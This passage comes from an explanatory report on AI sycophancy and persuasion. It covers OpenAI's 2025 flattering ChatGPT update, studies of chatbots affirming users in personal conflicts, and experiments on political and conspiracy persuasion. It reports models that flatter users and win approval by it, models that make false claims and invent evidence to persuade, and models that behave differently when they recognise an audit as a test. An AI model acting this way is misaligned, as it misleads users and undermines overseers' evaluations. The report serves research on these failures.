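| Check | What it could detect | Its limit in this case |
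|---|---|---|
| Offline tests on fixed datasets | Poor maths, coding or chat performance | None of them specifically tracked sycophancy |
| Safety tests | Help for malicious users, bad answers about suicide or health | Mostly ignored harm from flattering an ordinary user |
| A/B tests | Whether users liked the model and returned | Could not separate good advice from pleasant advice |
| Hands-on checks by experts | Anything odd in tone or manner | Gave an impression that managers could overrule |

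The A/B test counted thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks among its measures. Because OpenAI had trained the model to earn that kind of approval, the test was not an independent check. A good result was evidence that the training had worked, but little evidence that the advice had improved.

Accounts differ on how much the hands-on checks picked up. According to OpenAI, some testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. In both accounts, managers had a warning and launched anyway because the user results were good. OpenAI later called this the wrong decision.

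It is unclear why the public disliked a model that test users had liked. The people who complain loudly online may differ from the average user. Or, because each tester saw only their own conversations, the praise may have seemed deserved until people compared notes and found that everyone was getting it.

The ratings also covered too short a period. A thumbs-up records how a person feels about one answer, usually just after reading it. Someone might ask ChatGPT every evening for three weeks whether to leave a secure job, and give a thumbs-up to each reply, though each is a little more encouraging than the facts justify. If the person resigns and regrets it six months later, nobody will go back and change the ratings. A careful reviewer who saw the answers one at a time might have passed them all, because none was bad enough to stand out.

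Counting daily visits covers a longer period but treats dependence as success. OpenAI already had reason to worry about this from a month-long study with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in which 981 people used ChatGPT daily. Those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may not have caused those outcomes, since people who are struggling may turn to a chatbot more. Either way, more visits are poor evidence that users are doing well.

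### Whether to train on thumbs ratings at all

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process, give more weight to hands-on checks, and allow concerns about a model's behaviour to block a launch even when A/B tests looked good. It also promised an optional early testing phase for interested users and public notes on each update's known limitations. The company said it would revise its use of feedback to favour long-term satisfaction, but it did not promise to stop training on thumbs ratings.

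Some former insiders thought OpenAI should at least reconsider training on thumbs-up ratings. Ryan Lowe, a former employee, considered any use of this data risky because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong. Emmett Shear, briefly the company's interim chief executive in 2023, argued against training on user reactions at all. He reasoned that a model that learns to cheat on a maths test produces bad maths, while one that learns to cheat on user reactions ends up manipulating people. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, focused on testing and welcomed OpenAI's admission that it had no launch test for sycophancy.

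In a post also titled *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, the software developer Simon Willison argued that OpenAI's biggest mistake was overruling the experts on the basis of automated tests and A/B results when it decided to launch. He was also surprised that OpenAI had apparently not trained on the ratings this way before, after collecting them for years.

OpenAI argues that the ratings are worth keeping because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Users try things that no test designer has thought of, and their complaints helped expose the problems with the April update within two days. But users can also give a thumbs-down to an unwelcome truth, such as a frank verdict on a business plan, so somebody still has to check whether the response was at fault.

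One way to do that is to use complaints to choose what to check against evidence. OpenAI now does this for factual errors. For a ChatGPT update in August 2026, described in *GPT-5.6* (2026), OpenAI collected past conversations in which users had reported a mistake. It had the new models answer the same prompts, and a grading model with web access checked the answers for errors. GPT-5.6 Sol made roughly 60% fewer factual errors than its predecessor on these prompts. Using feedback this way doesn't reward flattery, but it can't find a pleasing falsehood that no user noticed.

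Replacing users with an AI judge does not fully solve the problem either. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small Llama model with an automated judge whose grading criteria emphasised values such as supportiveness and empathy. The model agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often than one trained with criteria that suppressed those values. The researchers deliberately chose values likely to cause trouble, so the result shows that the problem can occur but does not indicate how common it is.

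User approval also influences a company's decisions after training. In August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5 the default in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o. GPT-5 was less validating, and some users said they felt they had lost a friend. After a backlash, OpenAI restored GPT-4o within days for paying users. In October Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, warned staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, in a message that linked to a memo setting a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. OpenAI let customers choose a friendlier personality. In January 2026 it announced it would retire GPT-4o on 13 February. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in Fortune that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day by then, but the plan drew new protests, partly because people found its successor cold.

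### Sycophancy tests in current system cards

Developers publish test results in system cards, documents that accompany a new model. OpenAI measured how often sycophancy occurred in early A/B tests of GPT-5. According to Wizwand's benchmark listing, *Sycophancy Evaluation on Early A/B tests Online prevalence*, preliminary results showed that it fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users.

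The August 2026 card for GPT-5.6 in ChatGPT has no separate sycophancy test. The nearest equivalent is a test of emotional reliance, which measures whether the model encourages users to depend on it. It uses long conversations in which a simulated user reacts to each reply, which addresses the weakness of rating single answers. GPT-5.6 Sol followed OpenAI's policy in 96.1% of its messages, compared with 98.9% for the previous model. OpenAI considers the two results comparable. A model can avoid encouraging dependence and still praise a bad business plan, so the test covers only part of sycophancy.

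In the same simulations, GPT-5.6 Sol did significantly worse on self-harm, with 90.1% of messages within policy, down from 96.7%. OpenAI released it anyway, noting that undesirable responses had not increased in tests with real users. As in April 2025, one kind of test suggested a problem and another did not, but this time the reassuring test counted bad responses rather than satisfied users. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that its next major model did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm.

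In its June 2026 card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic described sycophancy as markedly improved over Sonnet 4.6, but said "wet blanket" replies, which are too discouraging, dismissive or moralising, had become slightly more common. Reporting both is useful because a model could get a perfect sycophancy score by disagreeing with everyone. Anthropic also tests whether its models give in to pressure or accept a false premise. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an outside summary of the April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview, puts that model ahead of every earlier Claude on nearly every honesty measure.

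Models increasingly recognise such tests, which makes good scores harder to interpret. Anthropic's main broad check is an automated audit of a model's behaviour across many simulated situations. In November 2026 it reported that Claude Mythos 5.2 had internally treated the situation as a test, and let this affect a substantive choice, in 43% of the audit's transcripts. The figure for Claude Opus 5.5 was 36%. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changes the model's behaviour, or even in which direction.

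## Personal advice: people prefer the chatbot that takes their side

The ratings behind the April 2025 update to ChatGPT showed that users liked flattery, but didn't measure how it affected them. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, March 2026) reports experiments on those effects. It concerns personal advice, especially about quarrels with partners, friends and relatives. Such questions have no answer key, so the user's approval is often the only score available.

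### Agreement that nobody can check

Earlier tests of sycophancy mostly measured whether a model would accept a false statement, such as "Nice is the capital of France". Such tests don't work for personal questions, such as whether a man owes his sister an apology, because there is no reference to check the answer against. Cheng and colleagues therefore studied social sycophancy, in which a model excessively affirms the user's actions, perspective or self-image. A model can do this even while contradicting the user, for example by answering "I think I did something wrong" with "You did what's right for you".

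A companion paper, *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025), connects this to the sociologist Erving Goffman's idea of "face", the self-image a person wants to keep up in front of others. A model can protect people's face by praising them or by failing to correct them. In one example, a longboarder who has had bad falls and nearly been hit by a car asks how to become more fearless. A reply full of tips for building confidence leaves unchallenged the assumption that this person needs less fear.

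The *Science* paper counts only open approval. Its main measure is the action endorsement rate:

action endorsement rate = replies that explicitly affirm the action / (replies that explicitly affirm it + replies that explicitly do not)

GPT-4o sorted the replies. Two human annotators agreed with each other on 84% of the explicit cases, but on only 49% when they also had to distinguish implicit approval from neutrality. The researchers therefore left implicit and neutral replies out of the main figure.

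### How often models sided with the user

Between March and August 2025 the researchers tested 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek and Qwen on three sets of text:

| Dataset | Contents | Humans affirmed | Models affirmed, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended queries | 3,027 requests for personal advice | 39% | 87% |
| r/AmITheAsshole | 2,000 Reddit posts whose authors the community had judged in the wrong | 0% | 51% |
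| Problematic actions | 6,560 statements about deception, illegality, self-harm and similar acts | No figure | 47% |

The paper's headline figure, that AI models affirmed users 49% more often than humans did, is in percentage points. On the open-ended queries, the models' rate was 48 points higher than the human rate and more than double it. The 49 appears to be the average of 48, 51 and 47, which would count the human rate as zero on the other two datasets.

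The human score on the Reddit set had to be 0% because of how the researchers chose the posts. Users of r/AmITheAsshole describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong, and the researchers kept only posts where the top commenter said yes. A coin toss would have cleared about half of these posters. To separate leniency from poor judgement, one would also need to know how often the same models cleared posters whom the crowd had cleared.

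A crowd's verdict isn't ground truth either. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (Isley, Gaebler and colleagues, 2026) asked 200 people to judge posts from a pool of 100, all with a top comment that found the poster at fault. Participants agreed with that comment only 61.9% of the time. Even when a model also found the poster at fault, participants cleared the poster 27% of the time. A human baseline taken from a survey would therefore be well above zero. Cheng and colleagues report that their result also held against judgements from online crowdworkers, so the gap between chatbots and people probably shrinks but doesn't disappear.

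The 47% for problematic actions covers only replies that explicitly endorsed or rejected the user's statement. In an earlier version of the paper with the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), the models explicitly endorsed about 10% of all the statements, explicitly rejected about 12%, and did neither for the rest. Some of those other replies helped with a plan without commenting on it, which may encourage a user just as much as an endorsement. The models also differed widely. Among explicit verdicts, Qwen endorsed 22% and DeepSeek 71%.

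In July 2026 *Science* published an exchange about the choice of human baseline. In *Social calibration of sycophantic AI* (2026), Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University accepted that the experiments showed a causal effect but questioned the method. His main objection, quoted in Simanaitis's *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy* (2026), was that top-rated comments and expert replies may not resemble real social life, where humans flatter each other too. In *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response*, Cheng and colleagues conceded that any single baseline is imperfect, because people use the same chatbot as adviser, editor and assistant. They defended strangers with no stake in the quarrel as one sensible standard, and left open whether friends would side with the user more or less often. Meng's objection weakens the claim that AI flatters more than people do, but it doesn't affect the experiments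 on what flattery does.

### What one conversation changed

In the first two experiments, 1,605 people imagined themselves in one of four conflicts from r/AmITheAsshole. In one, a man spending Christmas at his brother's home tells their parents that his wife is pregnant, three weeks after his brother's wife miscarried. Some participants read a reply that called him thoughtful, and others read one that said he should have waited. They then rated how right they felt and how willing they were to apologise, improve matters or change their own behaviour. The affirming reply raised participants' belief that they were right by 62% in one experiment and 43% in the other, and lowered their willingness to take these steps by 28% and 21%. Participants also wrote a message to the other person in the conflict. Of those who had read the critical reply, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50%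 of those who had read the affirming one.

In the third experiment, 800 participants each recalled a real conflict similar to one of four examples, such as upsetting a partner by going to an ex's art show without mentioning it. They discussed it with a chatbot for eight turns. Both versions of the chatbot ran on GPT-4o and were told to stay polite and empathic. One was told to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other to treat them as the opposite.

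| Measure | Difference in points, sycophantic minus critical | Relative change |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in being right | +1.03 | +25% |
| Willingness to repair | −0.49 | −10% |
| Rated quality of the replies | +0.46 | +9% |
| Trust in the chatbot's competence | +0.43 | +8% |
| Trust in its integrity | +0.45 | +9% |
| Intention to use it again | +0.61 | +13% |

The scales ran to 7. A product team would normally collect figures like the last four, and the sycophantic version did better on all four. The first two would show the harm, but a company gets those figures only if it asks users about their quarrels.

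The effects were smaller for real conflicts than for imagined ones, perhaps because people know more about their own lives than about a scenario they have just read. The researchers had also chosen ambiguous, fairly minor conflicts, partly to avoid causing harm. They asked about intentions straight after the chat and did not check whether anyone later apologised or used the chatbot again. A person who has done nothing wrong may also be better off not apologising, and in the live chats nobody knew who had been at fault.

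### Why tone and labels made little difference

The first experiment tested whether people were responding to friendliness by giving each reply in two styles, one warm and chatty, the other neutral and machine-like. Style had no significant effect on participants' belief that they were right or on their willingness to repair. The affirming reply gave the same verdict and much the same reasons in both styles, so the two versions differed mainly in warmth.

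The sycophantic chatbot also usually leaves out the other person's point of view, which may matter more than the argument it makes. In the live chats, it considered that point of view in fewer than 10% of its messages, far less often than the critical chatbot did. Cheng and colleagues suggest that this keeps users focused on themselves, though the analysis was exploratory.

People can also mistake neutrally worded flattery for impartial judgement. Stanford University (2026) describes a user who had misled a girlfriend for two years by pretending to be unemployed. The model replied that these actions, "while unconventional", seemed to come from a genuine desire to understand the relationship. In the live experiment, participants called the chatbot objective or unbiased in 7% of written comments in one condition and 8% in the other. In the second experiment, participants who saw the advisor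 as more objective were more affected by its flattery.

Some participants in that experiment were also told that a human had written the reply, and others that an AI had. People who believed it came from an AI trusted it less and rated it lower, but the flattery changed their judgement about as much as it changed the others'. The label may have done little to reduce this effect because it identified the author without supplying the missing side of the story.

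*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested stronger labels on 2,610 people, using the same live-chat design. A banner saying the chatbot was AI had no detectable effect. A warning that it might agree with users even when they were wrong reduced their trust in it and their intention to return, but did not reliably change their belief that they were right or their willingness to repair the relationship. The estimates do not rule out a small benefit. Every participant talked to a sycophantic chatbot, so the experiment could not test whether the original effect replicates.

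### The missing neutral chatbot

The live experiment compared a supportive chatbot with a critical one, so it can't show how much of the 25% gap came from flattery and how much from criticism. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge this and explain that participants often took neutral replies as approval.

A later project with some of the same researchers did include a neutral chatbot. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o write a reply without instructions to take a side, then used a second pass to remove any validating language. In an experiment with 1,099 people, one conversation with the sycophantic chatbot did not make them blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than one with the neutral chatbot. In a separate three-week study, users of the sycophantic chatbot felt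 more certain of their views than users of a chatbot that challenged them, but no more certain than users of the neutral one.

These results suggest that criticism produced part of the original gap. They don't refute the finding, because blaming someone else is different from believing oneself in the right. In the three-week study, people who used the sycophantic chatbot were also slightly less satisfied with their real-world social interactions, at 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70.

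The preference for flattery held up better. Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three chatbots without labels and choose one to continue with, and 54.6% chose the sycophantic one, 2.4 times the average share of the other two. Those who chose it tended to say it understood them best, but they were no more likely than other participants to say it gave the most useful advice. If one-sided replies count as the errors, 2.4 corresponds to *r* in the selection arithmetic, although many of those replies may have been right.

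Honest advice can also win approval. Isley and colleagues had AI models rewrite critical replies so that they acknowledged the poster's perspective but still said the poster was in the wrong. Rewriting raised participants' ratings of human-written replies by 1.5 points on a seven-point scale, but raised ratings of AI-written replies by only 0.13, probably because these were already tactful. The rewritten human comments scored as more sycophantic on common measures of social sycophancy, even though the verdict had almost never changed. This problem affects measures that count validation and indirect language, and applies much less to the action endorsement rate.

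### When one side's story becomes the whole story

A reply can mislead even where no fact decides who was right. Suppose Mira tells a chatbot that her flatmate Tom held a dinner party the night before her exam. Tom separately tells the same chatbot that he announced the dinner three weeks earlier and that Mira agreed to it. The chatbot tells each of them that the other was inconsiderate. Neither has lied, and each reply fits the account it answers. But the verdict Mira received on Tom is based only on her side of the story. A fair reply to her would have been "If he gave you no warning, that was inconsiderate," because it shows what the judgement depends on.

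Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) reports that in real conversations, Claude sometimes agreed outright that the other party was in the wrong, with only the user's account to go on. In a sample of about 38,000 personal guidance conversations, an automatic classifier found sycophancy in 9% overall and in 25% of those about relationships. The rate was 18% when users pushed back against Claude and 9% when they did not. Anthropic then trained newer models on invented relationship scenarios, and Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 when giving relationship guidance. Anthropic can't say how much of the improvement came from that training, because much else changed between the models.

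Researchers can test for one-sidedness without knowing who was right. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) describes a check that presents a model with the same conflict from each person's side. If the model tells each person they did nothing wrong, it has judged the conflict inconsistently. The check only works for conflicts in which at least one person was at fault, because when both behaved reasonably, clearing both is consistent.

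Isley and colleagues instead retold each post in the third person and compared the verdicts. A model scores 0.5 if it assigns the same blame in both versions, and higher if it is more lenient when the person involved is the one asking. GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash scored between 0.47 and 0.50, so they showed no favouritism on this test. Telling Claude Sonnet 5 to be more receptive raised its score from 0.47 to 0.56. When it reached a verdict first and then rewrote the reply more tactfully, it scored 0.48. But a third-person version of Mira's story still leaves out Tom's announcement. A model could score exactly 0.5 and still give her a confident verdict based on incomplete evidence, unless it asked what Tom would say.

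## Political persuasion: more claims, more opinion change, less accuracy

A political argument often ends in a judgement that nobody can look up, such as whether a country should raise its fuel tax, but it usually rests on factual claims that people can check. Researchers can therefore measure both how far a political advisor shifts people's opinions and how many of its claims are true. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues did this in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (*Science*, December 2025), which covers three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. They had 19 AI models argue about 707 political issues and checked 466,769 of the models' claims. The methods that made the models more persuasive generally also made them less accurate.

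### How the experiments measured persuasion

Participants rated their agreement with a political stance on a three-question scale from 0 to 100 and explained their view in writing. Those in the treatment group then chatted for 2 to 10 turns with a model that the researchers had told to argue for the stance, and answered the same questions again. Because ratings can drift when people think about a question twice, there was also a control group that had no persuasive conversation. The persuasive effect is the gap between the two groups' final ratings, adjusted for where people started. If both groups start at 50, and the treatment group finishes at 61 and the control group at 51, the effect is 10 points. An average of 10 points could mean that everyone moved by 10 or that one person in five moved by 50 and the rest didn't move.

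The software randomly picked one of eight prompts for each conversation. The basic prompt only told the model to be as persuasive as it could. The information prompt told it to present plenty of facts and evidence. Five others told it to tell stories, appeal to the listener's moral values, show that similar people agreed, draw out the listener's views before arguing ("deep canvassing"), or borrow techniques from parliamentary debates. The eighth described all these strategies and let the model choose.

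The team also trained a reward model, built from GPT-4o, on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how persuasive a reply would be. At each turn the persuading model wrote 12 candidate replies, or 20 in the last experiment, and the participant saw the one with the highest predicted effect. The reward model works like those in RLHF, except that it predicts opinion change instead of approval and was used here only to choose between finished replies. Reinforcement learning on opinion change goes further by training the persuading model itself.

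To check accuracy, GPT-4o first extracted every fact-checkable claim. The number of these claims in a conversation is its information density. A version of GPT-4o with web search then scored each claim from 0 to 100, and the researchers counted scores above 50 as accurate. According to the paper's 2025 preprint, two professional fact-checkers independently assessed 198 messages, and their results correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.87 for the number of claims and 0.84 for accuracy. The accuracy measure therefore relies mostly on an AI system's judgement, and all the messages in the human check came from a single version of GPT-4o.

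### Which methods moved opinion

The information prompt moved opinion the most, by 10.60 points, compared with 8.34 for the basic prompt. Deep canvassing and appeals to moral values did worse than simply telling the model to be persuasive. Giving the model details about the listener added only 0.43 points. Larger models were more persuasive, by about 1.6 points for each tenfold increase in training computation.

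With the information prompt, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, of which 62% were accurate. With other prompts it made fewer than 10, of which 78% were accurate. The average conversation therefore contained at least nine false claims with the information prompt and about two at most with the others. It also contained roughly twice as many true claims with the information prompt, so a person could leave the less accurate conversation both better informed and more misinformed. GPT-4.5's accuracy also fell with the information prompt, from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another.

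Changes in training show the same tendency, with one exception:

| Change | Persuasion, in points | Accurate claims, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model picks the replies (open Llama models) | +2.32 | −2.22 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on persuasive conversations (same models) | +0.26, not significant | +4.89 |
| OpenAI's newer training of GPT-4o (March 2025 version against August 2024) | +3.50 | −12.53 |

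The reward model made a small Llama model about as persuasive as the far larger August 2024 GPT-4o, and added about one claim per conversation. Models trained by supervised fine-tuning to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment became more accurate but not detectably more persuasive, so learning from successful persuaders doesn't have to reduce accuracy. The third row compares two products whose training OpenAI has not described in detail, and nothing in the experiments indicates that OpenAI was trying to make GPT-4o more persuasive.

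Across the eight prompts, each additional claim was associated with about 0.30 points more persuasion. The correlation between the number of claims and persuasion was 0.77, with a wide 95% interval from 0.09 to 0.99. Across all experimental conditions, information density accounted for 44% of the explainable differences in persuasion.

Most of what the models told people was true. Across all the conversations, the checker rated 81% of claims accurate.

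### False claims in the most persuasive conversations

To estimate how far a determined campaigner could shift opinion, Hackenburg and colleagues used a statistical model to find the most promising combinations of AI model, prompt, personalisation and training. The 500 conversations predicted to be most persuasive moved opinion by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 on average, and moved people who had initially disagreed by 26.1 points.

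| | Average condition | Most persuasive conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Checkable claims per conversation | 5.6 | 22.5 |
| Share inaccurate | 16.0% | 30.0% |
| False claims per conversation | 0.9 | 6.75 |
| True claims per conversation | 4.7 | 15.75 |

The last two rows are approximate because they come from multiplying the first two, and the error rate may differ between long and short conversations. The preprint's figures were slightly lower, at 22.1 claims with 29.7% inaccurate, or about 6.6 false claims.

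False claims rose about 7.5-fold, while true ones rose a little more than threefold. If the error rate had stayed at 16%, 3.6 of the 22.5 claims would have been false. The larger number of claims therefore explains slightly less than half of the increase in false claims, and the higher error rate explains the rest. A campaigner who tracked only the 15.9-point change in opinion would miss both the additional claims and the higher error rate.

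### Did the false claims do the persuading?

These results have two possible explanations. False claims might persuade better than true ones, perhaps because an advisor can invent whatever suits its case. Or claims might persuade whether or not they are true, and a model that has to produce more of them might make more mistakes. Hackenburg and colleagues ran two tests, and both favoured the second explanation.

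In the first test, the researchers told Llama-3.1-405B to use fabricated information. Its share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.51 percentage points compared with the ordinary information prompt, while its persuasive effect fell by a statistically insignificant 0.73 points. This test is weak because the instruction changed the error rate so little that even a real advantage for false claims would have been hard to detect. The second test compared all the experimental conditions. Once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims, conditions with more inaccurate claims were not more persuasive.

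David Rand, one of the senior researchers, told Science News, "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth" (*Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*). He suspects that a model asked for more and more facts runs out of good ones and starts giving poor ones. In the selection arithmetic, this is the case where *r* is close to 1 and the damage comes from a higher *q*. This case requires only that listeners don't penalise false claims.

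In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI models with human persuaders, including 56 elite competitive debaters who could choose the issues, research them in advance and earn prizes of up to £1,000. The models still moved opinion by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Participants' ratings of whether their conversation partner had "lied or made things up" were almost unrelated to the share of false claims (correlation 0.05). Their feeling of having learned a lot was as strongly associated with false claims as with true ones.

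The number of claims accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasion between 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, while the number of accurate claims accounted for only 75%. If listeners had been discounting false claims, the number of accurate claims should have predicted persuasion better than the total number did.

In an experiment from the same project, the researchers reduced the number of claims by making the AI write at human speed and in messages of about 55 words, down from 294. Its claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12, and its persuasive effect fell by 4.2 points, making it as persuasive as debaters the team had coached using the AI that beat them. The limits also changed the length and pace of the messages, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the number of claims. The drop was about 0.17 points per claim removed, less than the 0.30 per claim in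 the earlier study, which may mean that additional claims matter less when there are already many.

*Just the Facts* (2026), which tested versions of a chatbot that argues against conspiracy theories, fits the quantity account less well. Telling the chatbot to keep its replies as short as possible roughly halved their length without a detectable loss of persuasion. Telling it to persuade without evidence or reasoned counterarguments weakened its effect much more, and belief fell by an average of only 3.81 points. A version with the facts but no instruction to persuade reduced belief by 11.62 points, about as much as the standard version. Short replies can still contain the strongest facts, so a few relevant facts may be enough to weaken a specific false belief.

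More claims don't always bring a higher error rate either. In the 2026 experiments with debaters, the AI models made many more claims than the human persuaders, yet some models were more accurate on average than the humans and others were far less accurate. The error rate depends on the model as well as on how many facts it has to supply.

### Persuading voters in three countries

Hause Lin and colleagues tested chatbots on voters before three national elections and published the results in *Nature* on the same day as the *Science* paper. In the American experiment, more than 2,300 people exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that supported Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The researchers had told the chatbot to be respectful and stick to facts, according to *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025).

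Waldron (2026), in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*, reports that the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward Harris on a 100-point scale, about four times the effect of traditional advertisements tested during the previous two presidential elections. The pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 1.51 points toward Trump. These shifts rarely changed how the Americans planned to vote. Among 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles, however, chatbots moved opponents' attitudes and voting intentions by about 10 points. Feelings about Harris and Trump were probably more settled than feelings about the Canadian and Polish candidates.

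Lin and colleagues analysed 27 rhetorical strategies and also found that supplying factual information was among the best predictors of successful persuasion. When they stopped the chatbot from using facts, it became much less persuasive.

The chatbots were told to stick to facts, and most of their claims were accurate, but in all three countries the chatbots supporting right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those supporting left-leaning ones. Because the AI fact-checker might be politically biased, the researchers also had politically balanced groups of ordinary people judge the claims, and their judgements supported the finding. Gordon Pennycook, another senior researcher, pointed out that this matches a pattern on social media, where users on the right share more inaccurate information. The models may have picked up this imbalance from their training text.

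In the American experiment, the less accurate chatbot was also less persuasive. This is poor evidence that inaccuracy made it less persuasive, because the two chatbots promoted different candidates to different voters.

### Can accurate persuasion match inaccurate persuasion?

Most of the issues in the *Science* paper are policy questions, and an honest advocate can usually find true claims for either side. An advisor arguing for a false conclusion has fewer true claims to draw on. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, studied this case with 3,996 Americans.

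Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. GPT-4o then argued for or against it. Fact-checking classified 91% of the theories as false and 2% as true, so arguing against them nearly always meant arguing for the truth. The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o with its safeguards removed, the second used the standard version, and the third used the standard version with instructions to use only accurate and truthful arguments.

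| Version of GPT-4o | False claims when arguing for the theory | Rise in belief | False claims when arguing against it | Fall in belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | 26.5% | 13.6 | 11.8% | 12.1 |
| Standard | 22.8% | 11.9 | 4.5% | 12.9 |
| Told to be accurate | 5.9% | 4.6 | 4.0% | 11.0 |

(These experiments counted a claim as false only if it scored below 40, a stricter test than in the *Science* paper.)

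In the first two experiments, the truth had no significant advantage. Jones and colleagues found a similar result among listeners who were not already very confident. Participants also rated the arguments for the conspiracy theories as stronger and more informative than the arguments against them, so an approval score would have favoured the misleading advisor.

With the instruction to be accurate, arguments against the theories worked about as well as before, but arguments for them lost roughly two thirds of their effect. The average shift toward a theory divided by the average shift away from it, a rough equivalent of *r*, was about 1.1 and 0.9 in the first two experiments and 0.4 in the third. Accurate persuasion can therefore work as well as inaccurate persuasion, at least when the conclusion is true.

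The third experiment qualifies the idea that only the number of claims matters. The models made about as many relevant claims as in the second experiment (12.0 per conversation compared with 12.6), but the case for the theories became much weaker. This was partly because the model made no real attempt to promote the theory in 14.8% of the conversations where it was supposed to, and often ended up arguing against it while presenting the facts. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. But even when the model did argue for the theory, it had only 64% of the standard version's effect. False claims therefore seem to account for some of the persuasion when the conclusion is false.

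Even with the instruction, the advisor could still mislead people with true claims. A model can pick out suggestive facts, omit the context and leave the listener to draw the wrong conclusion, which researchers call paltering. Among the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, arguments for the theories still raised belief by 10.7 and 11.5 points in the first two experiments and by 5.1 in the third. A fact-checker who scored each claim separately would have rated many of these conversations highly.

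A fourth experiment used four newer models and explicitly allowed them to invent evidence:

| Model | False claims when told to promote the theory | Change in belief |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40.7% | +23.2 |
| Grok 4 | 82.1% | +20.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88.6% | +16.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6% | −14.0 |

Of the three models that cooperated, Claude made the fewest false claims and raised belief the most. Three models are too few to establish a trend, but these results give no sign that making more false claims is more persuasive. GPT-5.2 mostly ignored the instruction and argued against the theory, so a developer can evidently build a model that resists this kind of request.

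Costello and colleagues also asked participants in the fourth experiment to write a social media post about their theory and say how likely they would be to share it. Among people who heard the case against a theory, the share willing to post in its favour fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the share willing to post against it rose by 22.2. Claude, Grok and Gemini increased the share willing to post in favour by at most 8.8 points, and none of these increases was statistically significant. A score based on what people would say in public would therefore have favoured the truth here, unlike one based on belief shift. Twitter's retweets showed the opposite pattern, perhaps because people are more careful about a claim when they have to write it themselves. However, nobody published the posts in this experiment.

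The false beliefs were also easy to correct. In the first experiment, after a second conversation that rebutted the false claims, people believed the theory less than they had at the start. But ordinary users who have been misled may never have such a conversation.

### Attention outside a paid survey

Participants in these experiments had signed up for a study, and most were paid for their time. In the *Science* paper, they could collect their fee after two turns but stayed for seven on average, or about nine minutes, which suggests that many found the conversation interesting. But voters with other things to do might never start such a conversation, let alone read 20 or more claims about planning law. Rand calls getting people to engage with a chatbot in the first place a high bar. Voters also hear from the other side and can close the chat window.

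In ordinary life, a campaign that hid its chatbot's intention to persuade might also be more persuasive than the experiments suggest. Lin and colleagues' participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia (2025), and *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that disclosing this intention makes a chatbot less persuasive. The chatbot in the 2026 study, a newer model prompted to use facts and evidence, made 2.01 claims per message. The average in the *Science* paper was 0.70, but that figure includes many weaker models and all eight prompts.

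Opinion change also fades. In the first *Science* experiment, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues contacted their participants again after 5 to 10 months and found that the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, while the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. A belief-shift score taken at the end of the chat would have missed this decline.

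## Models trained to win over an audience

The political experiments used human listeners. Training a model on listeners' reactions takes far more reactions than researchers can easily collect from people, so they often have another AI model play the audience. Two studies did this and then checked the trained models for invented facts. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) rewarded models for winning customers, votes and likes. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) rewarded them for convincing a juror. Invented facts became more common in most of the first study's tests and in all of the second's, where they were also much easier to measure.

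### Customers, voters and social media users

El and Zou trained two open models that are small by current standards, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Each has about 8 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. The models wrote sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign speeches from the biographies of congressional candidates, and social media posts from news articles. El and Zou instructed them to win people over while staying faithful to the source.

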